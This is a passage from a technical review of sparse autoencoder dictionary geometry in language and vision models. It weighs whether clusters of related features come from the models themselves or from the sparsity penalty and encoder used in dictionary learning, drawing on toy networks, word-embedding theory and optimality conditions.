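where the Yⱼ are independent draws from a standard bell curve and E is the average over them. Dürre, Tyler and Vogel (2015), in *On the eigenvalues of the spatial sign covariance matrix*, prove that rescaling keeps the axes and their order, and that the ratio between a larger eigenvalue and a smaller one never increases. When many dimensions contribute to the length of a vector, the denominator hardly varies, so δᵢ is almost proportional to λᵢ. The baseline then has nearly the same spectrum as the activations, apart from a small amount of sampling noise.

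Li and colleagues report that the spectrum of activations falls off less steeply than the dictionary's. If this holds for the activations used to build the baseline, the baseline's spectrum would also fall off less steeply than the dictionary's, because rescaling can only bring the eigenvalues closer together. The baseline would then leave some of the dictionary's stretching unexplained, and the comparison would not show whether the rest comes from the model or from the way an SAE allocates its latents.

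Trends across layers weakly support the same conclusion. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits power laws to activation covariances in other transformers. The fitted exponent increases with depth and decreases during training. If Gemma-2-2b behaved similarly, the baseline would be steepest in late layers. The dictionary's slope instead returns to −0.25 at layer 24.

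Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single axis holds 78% of the activation variance in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2b. They trace such dominant axes to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions and often at a few token positions. A fitted slope can hide such an axis. If the other eigenvalues followed the −0.47 line, the first would be about 400 times too large for that line, but as one point among 100 it would change the slope only to about −0.73. The participation ratio would reveal the axis, because it would be only 1.6 for the whole spectrum.

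A baseline that included this axis would not resemble a real dictionary. After rescaling, the axis would still hold about 54% of the variance, and the typical absolute cosine between two directions would also be about 0.54. In real dictionaries, very few directions lie near the axis. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Gemma-2-2b, about 99% of the latents that ever fired had a squared cosine below 0.03 with it, and only two pointed mostly along it. SAEs do not allocate directions to axes in proportion to their variance, since one or two latents are enough to reconstruct a single axis, however large its variance.

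A sensible baseline has to leave out the dominant axis. Researchers could exclude the first token of each text, which reduces the axis's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They could also subtract the axis from every activation before computing the covariance, or rescale real activations instead of Gaussian draws. If only a few tokens have massive activations, those tokens would contribute only a few directions when real activations are used, whereas a Gaussian with the same covariance spreads their effect over every draw.

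An existing measurement offers a simple check on any of these baselines. For each decoder direction d in a layer-12 dictionary, Li and colleagues calculated

(1/n) Σ i (pᵢ · d)²

where pᵢ is the i-th axis of the activations, in order of decreasing variance. The score is the average position of the direction in that order. Random directions score about 0.5, and directions that favour high-variance axes score lower. If the activations followed a −0.47 power law, covariance-matched directions would average about 0.35. Li and colleagues used the score to compare frequent and rare latents, but comparing its average with these two reference values would show how closely a dictionary follows the activations.

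### A vision dictionary

Uneven spreading also occurs in a vision model. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. Each token represents an image patch and has a 768-dimensional activation. A random dictionary of this size has about 42 directions per dimension, so it is spread almost evenly, with scaled eigenvalues between about 0.71 and 1.33.

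Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with random directions and with an approximate Grassmannian frame, an arrangement that keeps the largest cosine between any two directions as small as possible. The trained dictionary had more pairs with high cosines than either. It started from random directions and became less evenly spread during training. Its singular values also fell off faster than those of either comparison set. These values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues if the average direction is near zero.

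This implies a lower effective rank, another measure of how many dimensions a cloud uses. The usual formula divides each singular value by the sum of them all and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) applies effective rank to activations, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses it to compare groups of latents within a dictionary. The leverage dispersion in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* is a related quantity, but it concerns individual latents instead of axes.

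Some DINOv2 latents form nearly opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. These pairs contribute to the extremes of the cosine distribution, but they are different from clumps of similar latents. A spectrum cannot distinguish opposite pairs from clumps, because reversing a direction leaves its squared coordinates unchanged and affects the covariance only through the average direction.

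Fel and colleagues also tested whether latents that are active together have similar directions. Across pairs of latents, joint activity and the dot product between directions had a correlation of 0.28, so one explained only about 8% of the variance in the other. They add that linear reconstruction may itself guarantee a positive relationship. If Z contains the latents' activities and D their directions, the reconstruction is ZD, and the sum over all pairs of joint activity times dot product is

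tr(ZᵀZDDᵀ) = ‖ZD‖²

This is the total squared size of the reconstructed activations, so it is always positive. Features that fire together could therefore show a weak tendency to lie close together in any SAE that reconstructs its inputs well. The same applies to the lobes in Gemma-2-2b.

Fel and colleagues suggest that the spectrum is uneven because the activations vary more in some dimensions than in others and the SAE assigns more directions to the high-variance ones. A covariance-matched baseline would test this, but neither of their comparison sets has the covariance of the activations. Their dictionary's shape is also more likely than usual to reflect the activations, because their SAE requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to one. They added this constraint to make the SAE's results more stable, but it also keeps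 the directions within the region that the activations occupy, which accounts for some of the dictionary's shape.

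## The view that the model arranges its features this way

Related features could already lie close together in the model before anyone trains an SAE, though some of a dictionary's shape may come from the SAE itself. The best argument for this is that when features have to share too few dimensions, overlap between those that occur together can help the model instead of harming it. This occurs in small networks with known features, where no SAE is involved. A theory of word embeddings, also without an SAE, predicts neighbourhoods, parallelograms and circles from counts of which words appear together.

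### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues built a network whose features are known and have realistic correlations. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding prepositions and other very common words. For every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared, ignoring order and repetition. Each of the 1.6 million training samples is a bag of words, represented as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones.

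An autoencoder compresses this list into m numbers and then rebuilds it. Each word i has a direction wᵢ with m coordinates, and the compressed vector is the sum of the directions of all the words present. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other words j. The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is interference from the rest. In the simple superposition picture, interference is noise, which a negative offset bᵢ and the ReLU help to remove.

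Interference can also do useful work. Suppose that documents mention holidays only in connection with Christmas or Easter, and never with both. A document then contains "Christmas" and "holiday", or "Easter" and "holiday", or none of the three words. A network with two dimensions can place "Christmas" 60 degrees to one side of "holiday" and "Easter" 60 degrees to the other, and give each direction a squared length of 2/3. The dot product of "holiday" with either of the others is 1/3, and that of "Christmas" with "Easter" is −1/3. For a document about Christmas, the reconstruction is

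Christmas: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

holiday: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

Easter: 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

All three values are correct without a ReLU or an offset. The signal from "Christmas" gives only two-thirds of its own value, and interference from "holiday" adds the remaining third. The same interference also cancels the interference from "Christmas" on "Easter".

Two dimensions are enough because the entry for "holiday" always equals the sum of the other two, so the data vary in only two dimensions. In other words, their covariance matrix has rank 2. Prieto and colleagues show that whenever the rank is at most m, the best linear autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, and the interference on word i is

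(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

This is exactly the missing part of the signal. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, meaning a limited number of dimensions hold most of the variance. Interference is then mostly signal plus some error, part of which the ReLU can still remove.

Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours this solution. To recover a word from its own signal alone, the network needs a direction of length about one, so recovering d words this way requires a total squared length of about d. The best linear solution is a projection onto m dimensions, and its total is exactly m. In the holiday example, the totals are 3 and 2. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, they are 10,000 and 200, so on average only 2% of a word's reconstruction would come from its own signal and the rest would come from other words.

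This argument compares two ideal cases. A real network could also keep its weights smaller by ignoring rare words, and a projection onto 200 dimensions loses any variance outside them. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full mathematical account of when a network will learn each solution. In one experiment, they gave networks 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations, like those of the months. Networks with a ReLU and fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, they put the features in opposite pairs, as Elhage and colleagues had found for independent features. The correlations were the same throughout, so the geometry also depends on the amount of compression.

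In the networks trained on text, the two mechanisms work together. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the reconstruction almost entirely misses it. But on real samples, the reconstruction explains more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" appears, and other words improve the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the samples that contain it. When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative offset suppress the false positive.

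### Clusters without a sparse autoencoder

With 200 dimensions, UMAP plots of the word directions show distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contains smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, similar to the nested neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. As the compression argument predicts, the clusters weaken at 800 dimensions and return when Prieto and colleagues add weight decay. The comparison relies on maps, which can exaggerate gaps between groups, but t-SNE and a third mapping method also show the clusters.

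These autoencoders are not SAEs, because they compress their input instead of expanding it and have no sparsity penalty. Their features are words chosen in advance, and the feature directions are the networks' weights, so dictionary learning cannot be why "astronomy" is near "chemistry".

The networks also arranged the months in a circle, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they appear with. Mendel used a similar circle, of the days of the week, to argue that superposition is an incomplete account. In these networks, the circle arises from superposition itself when the features have realistic correlations.

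Related words cluster even when the reconstruction explains less than 30% of their variance, so a cluster is not evidence that the network represents its members well. A rare medical term can end up near other medical terms because of the documents it appears in, even though the network can barely detect the term itself. If the same happens in language models, a feature's neighbourhood indicates its general topic before the model has learned much about the feature itself.

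Constructive interference does not account for every word either. In an 800-dimensional network, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, were not recovered.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles when they used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and when they trained a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions. The transformer is only a limited step towards a language model, because its task at each position was to list all the words that had appeared so far, which is another bag-of-words problem, rather than to predict the next token.

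### Geometry from word counts

Word embeddings provide a more general link between text and geometry. The usual measure of how strongly two words attract each other is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(i, j) = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other in text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their overall frequencies. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. It is minus infinity for words that never appear together, which is a drawback.

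Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which geometry a popular embedding method learns. The method, word2vec, trains word vectors to distinguish pairs of words that appear near each other from random pairs. They simplified its loss function and proved that the vectors then approximate the matrix

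M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

as closely as d dimensions allow. M* is close to PMI when the two words appear together about as often as chance, but it always stays between −2 and 2. For a pair that appears together three times as often as chance, PMI is 1.10 and M* is 1.

If λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue of M* and φₖ its eigenvector, the k-th coordinate of word i is

√λₖ φₖ(i)

apart from a rotation of the whole space. Training learns these coordinates roughly one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. After training on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified vectors closely matched those of word2vec in both their geometry and their accuracy on standard tests. Each of the leading coordinates corresponded to a recognisable topic.

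The dot product of two word vectors therefore approximates M*, and words that appear together end up close together. Words that never appear together can also end up close if they appear alongside similar words, because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words and can only capture patterns that many words share.

### A worked parallelogram

Parallelograms need a further assumption. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) assume that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear together. The ratio Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ is then a product with one factor per attribute.

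Take four equally common words with two attributes, royalty and gender. Suppose that sharing the same royalty status multiplies the ratio by 1.6 and differing in it multiplies the ratio by 0.4. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The full set of ratios is

| | King | Queen | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
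| King | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Each two-by-two block of this table is the gender table multiplied by a royalty factor. Mathematicians call such a nested table a Kronecker product.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for the others, and let g be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. Then

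PMI(i, j) ≈ −0.24 + 0.69 rᵢrⱼ + 0.20 gᵢgⱼ

The constant is the same for all pairs and corresponds to a negative eigenvalue, so the embedding leaves it out. The other two terms are exactly the dot products of vectors with the coordinates (√0.69 r, √0.20 g). King is at (0.83, 0.45), queen at (0.83, −0.45), man at (−0.83, 0.45) and woman at (−0.83, −0.45). The analogy is now exact:

king − man + woman = (0.83, −0.45) = queen

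The logarithm matters because the ratios themselves contain a further term, 0.12 rᵢgᵢrⱼgⱼ, which depends on the combination of royalty and gender. This term would add a third coordinate of ±0.35, on which king − man + woman comes to 1.04 while queen is at −0.35. M* has a term of the same kind, but its weight is only about 0.014, and it is the first to disappear when the embedding has too few dimensions for all the terms.

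Real vocabularies do not contain every combination of attributes, and the attributes are not fully independent. Korchinski and colleagues tested how much this matters in a model with 12 attributes and 4,096 possible words. Analogies still worked very well after they deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise to the counts. In Wikipedia data, they set the counts to zero for the word pairs that define a type of analogy, such as each country with its nationality, and accuracy fell only slightly. An attribute affects how a word relates to thousands of others, so removing the counts for these pairs leaves most of the evidence for the attribute.

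The co-occurrence theory explains parallelograms among words, which combine several attributes. A dictionary with separate latents for royalty and gender would have no such parallelograms, like the dictionary with a "capital city" latent. The failed search for crystals among latents is therefore compatible with the theory but doesn't support it.

### Circles, trees and language models

Attributes that vary continuously produce curves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026). They proved that a matrix with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. The slowest pair of waves puts the months on a circle in calendar order, and faster waves add ripples. They used the same reasoning to predict an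 open curve for years in history and a distorted map for the American states. The predictions matched word embeddings and the internal representations of language models.

The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every count of two months appearing together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" still appear with some months more than others, and this is enough to recover the order of the months. Latents that rarely fire together could likewise be close to each other if the texts around them are similar.

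Hierarchies follow a comparable rule. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that links each noun to broader and narrower ones, and found that M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words. On their fitted curve for organisms, M* is about 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two links apart, and 0.014 for "bird" and "tree", which are four apart.

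Such a pattern gives broad distinctions larger eigenvalues than fine ones. For the four words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" alone, the fitted curve gives an eigenvalue of about 2.1 for the contrast between plants and animals and 1.8 for that between birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found the predicted order in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, where the match was much better than for shuffled words. A similar ordering of broad and fine topics in a model's features could contribute to a falling spectrum and to a broad division between code and prose. Nobody has derived the spectrum of an SAE dictionary this way, and that spectrum would also depend on how many latents the SAE assigns to each topic.

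### Correlations that fix the arrangement

If correlations in the data determine how features are arranged, networks with different seeds should arrange them the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this with small networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained evidence for k classes. The network compressed the input into m dimensions, which gave every class a direction, and then had to name the class with the most evidence.

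The inputs came in three versions. In the first, evidence for one class was independent of evidence for the others. In the second, each class had a partner that tended to be active with it. In the third, all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. For each version and size, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds and calculated the cosine between every pair of class directions. They then correlated these cosines between networks for all 45 pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean the relative closeness of the classes was identical in both networks.

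| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated inputs | Paired inputs | Globally correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Correlations across the whole set of classes made the arrangement nearly the same in every run. Pairing the classes had less effect, probably because it constrains few of the cosines. Only 45 of the 4,005 possible pairs among 90 classes are partners.

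These results support the claim that the data can determine the arrangement, but not the claim that related features move closer together. The paired classes settled at right angles, as correlated features did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues when there were enough dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues explain that this arrangement avoids interference, whereas the bag-of-words networks benefited from it. The task may explain the difference. Evidence for "Christmas" from "holiday" helps when a network has to list both words, but makes it harder to decide which of two classes has more evidence.

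Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify images from four datasets, and the cosines between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lay closer together. But when they started from a network pretrained on millions of other images and reached almost perfect accuracy on one of the datasets, the classes were about equally far apart, and their arrangement differed between runs. They suggest that classes cluster because the network confuses them. If so, the geometry depends on which classes a particular network has not yet learned to distinguish, as well as on the data.

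### How far the argument reaches

The evidence for the compression argument comes from small networks, and a language model may not be under the same pressure. The bag-of-words clusters were distinct with 50 words per dimension and weaker with 12.5. The 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2b has about seven latents per dimension. If the model had only that many features, the small-network results would suggest weak clustering without weight decay. The model probably has many more features, since wider dictionaries keep revealing specific latents, but nobody knows how many.

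Constructive interference also requires features to be active in the same activation vector. In the bag-of-words network, one vector represents 20 paragraphs, so all the words in them can interfere. A language model has a separate vector for every token. Two latents in the same lobe fire in the same 256-token blocks, but if they seldom fire on the same token, their overlap rarely affects anything. The argument extends to lobes only if each token's vector carries a summary of the surrounding text. This is plausible, because knowing the topic helps predict the next word, and Prieto and colleagues' transformer had to carry such a summary to do its task.

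The measurements that use co-firing on a single token give this view little support. In both Kendiukhov's gene model and the vision dictionary of Fel and colleagues, latents that fired together were only slightly closer than others. But neither result comes from a language model, and the theory does not predict a simple link between firing together and lying close. In the holiday example, "Christmas" and "Easter" point away from each other although they belong to the same topic.

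The co-occurrence theory has a different gap. Its proofs apply to embeddings with one fixed vector per word, while the activations of a language model depend on context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) narrows the gap a little by arguing that when a network learns to predict the next token, concepts emerge as principal components of the statistics of its training data. But a language model's geometry also changes as it processes a prompt, in ways that a table of word counts cannot predict. For example, Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that the ambiguous word "May" means the month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer.

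### A map of language or a part of the computation

The success of the co-occurrence theory makes it harder to infer a model's computation from its geometry. Word2vec only takes dot products of its vectors, yet those vectors form the same circles and parallelograms as a language model's. If co-occurrence counts are enough to produce a shape, finding that shape in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it.

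Nava and Wyart apply this reasoning to the right angles between broad and narrow categories. Other researchers had explained these angles by their function, since they would let a model change an animal from a bird to a fish without affecting whether it is an animal. Embeddings calculated from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone have nearly the same right angles, so Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

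This also weakens Mendel's argument that a list of features leaves out important information about their positions. If someone could regenerate most of the positions from a table of co-occurrences, the missing information would be mainly about language, and the explanation could be fairly short.

Some geometry does come from computation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The network's vectors for the cities still formed a map of the United States. A linear function fitted to some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the others. The network's accuracy was 98% with the full vectors, 93% when only the part that encodes the coordinates was kept, and 22% when that part was removed.

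Where a shape comes from and whether the model uses it are separate questions, since a model could inherit a circle of months from text and then use it to count forward from November. Interventions like the one on the city network can settle whether the model uses a shape. The equivalent for a dictionary would be to move features relative to each other while keeping them readable, and see whether the model gets worse. No one has done this for lobes or for neighbourhoods of latents, so even if the model does place related features together, it is unknown whether it uses their closeness.

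## The view that dictionary learning imposes the arrangement

The small networks that placed related features together did so without an SAE, but every measurement on a real dictionary depends on one. An SAE's training loss favors accurate and sparse reconstruction, and it is sometimes lowest when two features at right angles are reconstructed from a pair of latents only 45 degrees apart. Some of a dictionary's geometry may therefore come from the SAE's loss, width and encoder instead of the model.

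### How a sparsity penalty tilts a direction

Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" with perpendicular directions g and l of length one. A token about some other dog has the activation g, and a token about a labrador has g + l. On a labrador token, an SAE with one latent for each feature fires both at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sum of activations used in the sparsity penalty. A single latent with the direction (g + l)/√2 can reconstruct the token equally well by firing at √2, or about 1.41, which makes the penalty 29% lower. If the SAE penalises L0 instead, the reduction is 50%, because one latent fires rather than two.

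The dictionary with the lower sparsity penalty has one latent for labradors and one for all other dogs. The cosine between these latents is 1/√2, or about 0.71, although the underlying "dog" and "labrador" features are at right angles. Till (2024) argued early on, in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, that the penalty could make latents learn common combinations of features instead of individual ones.

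This is the mechanism behind absorption. For example, a latent for words starting with S may not fire on "short", because the latent for "short" already includes first-letter information. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reproduced the effect by training an SAE with four latents on four features at right angles, where one specific feature occurred only together with a more general one. The decoder direction for the specific feature combined both features. The encoder of the general latent gained a negative component that kept it from firing when the specific feature was present. The same pattern appeared more weakly when the specific feature sometimes occurred alone.

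### Dorrell's optimality condition

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out which combinations of angles and firing patterns an optimal dictionary can have. The loss is the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ Σ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i, which cannot be negative, and every decoder direction has length one. Dorrell shows that the loss used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has the same optimal solutions, apart from scaling. The analysis assumes that each token gets the best possible activations, whereas the encoder of a real SAE has to compute them in a single step and often falls short.

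At a minimum of the loss, no small change can lower it. To state what this requires, divide each latent's activation by its average over all tokens:

rᵢ = zᵢ / average(zᵢ)

Each token then has a list of relative activations (r₁, …, rₘ). For any latent d, let θᵢ be the angle between its direction and that of latent i. The list

(1 − cos θ₁, 1 − cos θ₂, …, 1 − cos θₘ)

must be a weighted average of the lists for tokens on which latent d is off. In geometric terms, it must lie in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Dorrell's own version subtracts 1 from every entry on both sides, which makes no difference to the condition.

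With only two latents, the condition becomes a simple range:

r_min ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ r_max

Here r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest relative activations of the second latent on tokens where the first is off. The table applies this to three cases.

| How the two latents fire | Second latent's relative activation when the first is off | Cosines the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each on 10% of tokens and always at the same strength | 0 or 10 | Any |
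| Never both off; the second varies between half and twice its average | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 or lower |
| The second fires only when the first does | 0 | Only 1 |

Independent sparse latents are stable at any angle. Two latents that are never both off are unstable if their directions are closely aligned, because they explain similar data and merging them loses little. A latent nested inside another, like "labrador" inside "dog", is unstable unless the two directions are identical.

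An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a strict hierarchy. Feature splitting removes the hierarchy by replacing the "dog" latent with separate latents for the breeds. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent, but it fires only on dogs that no more specific latent covers. In both cases, the resulting latents do not fire on the same token.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text from the training distribution, none of the 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 frequently active latents violated it. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from layer 4, 146 pairs violated it. Some pairs also violated it on French text, where a latent for French words inside English sentences fired so widely that a latent for an English grammatical pattern never fired without it.

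The 14 million pairs are weaker support for the theory than they appear, because most pairs of sparse latents satisfy the upper limit easily. If a latent fires on 1% of tokens at a steady strength, its relative activation is 100 whenever it fires, while 1 − cos θ is never more than 2. A single firing without the other latent is therefore enough to satisfy the limit. The result confirms that the dictionary had no perfectly nested pairs among its frequent latents, but it gives almost no information about their angles.

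The condition for larger sets also allows a wide range of angles. Dorrell tested it on the 25 latents whose pairwise scores were closest to failing, using a score that exceeds 1 when a set violates the condition. With 100 other latents in each set, the median score on English text was only about 0.19 to 0.26. The loss thus affects the geometry mainly through splitting and absorption, which change what each latent represents.

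### Clusters from splitting alone

Suppose that there are ten equally common breeds of dog, and that the model gives "dog" and each breed directions at right angles, all of length one. A token about breed i has the activation g + lᵢ. A narrow dictionary with room for one dog latent does best to point it at the average of these activations. A wide dictionary can have ten latents, each pointing in the direction

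dᵢ = (g + lᵢ)/√2

Any two of these directions share only g, so their cosine is 0.5. Each has a cosine of about 0.74 with the narrow dictionary's single latent. Nearest neighbours in the random Gemma-2-2b dictionary reach a cosine of only about 0.08. Splitting has turned eleven orthogonal features into a tight cluster of ten latents, much like the family of San Francisco latents. If the shared feature were twice as strong as the specific ones, the cosines within the cluster would rise to 0.8.

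The same process can create neighbourhoods inside larger regions. If a labrador token combines equally strong features for "animal", "dog" and "labrador", and a single latent reconstructs the whole combination, that latent has a cosine of 2/3 with the equivalent latent for poodles, 1/3 with the one for Siamese cats and zero with latents on unrelated subjects. A map of these latents would show dogs close together within a wider region for animals, even though all the underlying features are at right angles.

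Evidence from real dictionaries agrees with this account. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that latents of a large SAE often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one, as expected if the specific latents contain a share of the general features.

Widespread splitting would also change the spectrum. If all 16,384 latents belonged to families of eleven, with cosines of 0.5 between members, and the families pointed in random directions, the participation ratio of the whole dictionary would fall from about 2,020 to 1,540. A few families would barely change it. Equal families would probably not produce the steep decline over the top 100 axes at layer 12, because that decline would require some shared components to be much more common than others.

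### The limit of a very wide dictionary

Splitting can keep lowering the sparsity penalty until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. If two latents with different unit directions reconstruct a token as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, the length of that sum is less than z₁ + z₂. An extra latent in the direction of the sum therefore gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. With enough latents, a dictionary can reconstruct every token using at most one of them.

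Dorrell shows that the number of latents needed depends on the number of rays that start at the decoder's constant vector b and pass through the data. Tokens on the same ray can share a latent, and tokens within a distance λ of b do not need one. As λ approaches zero, the best position for b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

The dictionary in this limit is a list of the directions from b to the activations. Its clusters are clusters of activations, and it shows little about which features the model combined to make those activations. A match between the spectrum of a very wide dictionary and that of rescaled activations would therefore result from the dictionary's width.

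Current SAEs are far from this limit. In the Gemma-2-2b dictionary that Li and colleagues studied, about 41 latents fire per token, so most activations are still built from many parts. Extra width pushes a dictionary toward the limit, but direct comparisons between widths are needed to measure how quickly real dictionaries move that way.

### Changing the encoder or the penalty

If the arrangement depends on the SAE, changing the SAE but not the model should change the cosines. This clearly happens with the opposite pairs among latents that fire very often. When an SAE does not allow negative activations, a property that varies in both directions needs two latents. For data consisting of a single number, Dorrell proves that, when λ is small, one latent is enough if the number is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens. Otherwise the best solution is two latents with a cosine of −1.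 The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations, so their angle comes from the architecture.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder more radically in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

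Suppose an activation equals d₁, the direction of one latent, and a second latent has direction d₂, whose cosine similarity with d₁ is 0.7. An encoder that takes dot products gives the second latent an input of 0.7, so it may fire unnecessarily. Matching pursuit selects d₁ and subtracts it, which leaves nothing for the second latent to reconstruct. With matching pursuit, a dictionary can therefore contain closely aligned directions that don't interfere with each other.

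Costa and colleagues trained standard and matching pursuit SAEs on four vision models, including DINOv2, with 25 latents per dimension. In the standard SAEs, the cosines between decoder directions peaked sharply at zero. In the matching pursuit SAEs, they were spread more widely, and many were well away from zero. The standard dictionaries could still contain clusters despite the sharp peak, because a latent in a cluster of eleven has only ten close neighbours among thousands of other latents.

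An experiment with a known answer shows the distortion more directly. Costa and colleagues generated data from 20 features in 20 dimensions: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. A child could be active only when its parent was. In the simplest version, all the features were at right angles, but different SAEs learned different arrangements:

- Standard ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs aligned the children with their parents, as absorption predicts. (BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs.)
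- Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents must reconstruct the input without help from the rest, sometimes avoided this. When they did, they introduced negative cosines between siblings.
- The matching pursuit SAE recovered the correct directions.

Matching pursuit can also distort the arrangement. When siblings had a true cosine of 0.9, it kept parents and children apart but did not reproduce the siblings' closeness. Costa and colleagues designed it for hierarchies, so its success on a hierarchy does not show that it would be more accurate on a language model.

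Other researchers have changed the loss. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for high cosine similarity between latents, and they report that it reduced absorption by 65% and composition, the merging of independent features into one latent, by 15%. Their SAE did about as well as traditional ones on most downstream tasks, so at least some of the extra alignment in ordinary dictionaries is unnecessary.

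The 15% reduction also suggests that only some of the closeness can be avoided. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by taking each latent's highest cosine with any other latent and averaging over the dictionary. If Korznikov and colleagues used the same measure, a penalty on high cosines lowered the average nearest-neighbour cosine only modestly, for example from 0.40 to 0.34. A stronger penalty might lower it further, but it might also worsen reconstruction. *C²R* (2026) argues that such a uniform penalty can destroy rare features too early in training, and instead weights its penalty by the activation strength of similar latents.

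*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of decoder directions. This penalty directly affects the spectrum, because the participation ratio generally rises as the average squared cosine falls. A researcher could flatten a dictionary's spectrum by increasing the weight of the penalty, without changing the model.

### Which concepts each architecture can separate

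The encoder also determines which latents exist. Hindupur and colleagues describe each type of SAE by the region of activation space where one of its latents fires. A latent can represent a single concept cleanly only if this region fits the shape of the concept.

| SAE type | Region in which a latent fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Concepts that a flat boundary separates from the others |
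| TopK | A set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE, their own design | An area defined by distances to learned points | Concepts that lie far enough apart |

They tested these predictions on artificial two-dimensional data in which a straight line could not separate some clusters from the rest. They scored latents with F1, which is high only when a latent fires on most of a cluster and on little else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored a perfect 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. SpaDE latents scored 1 on both.

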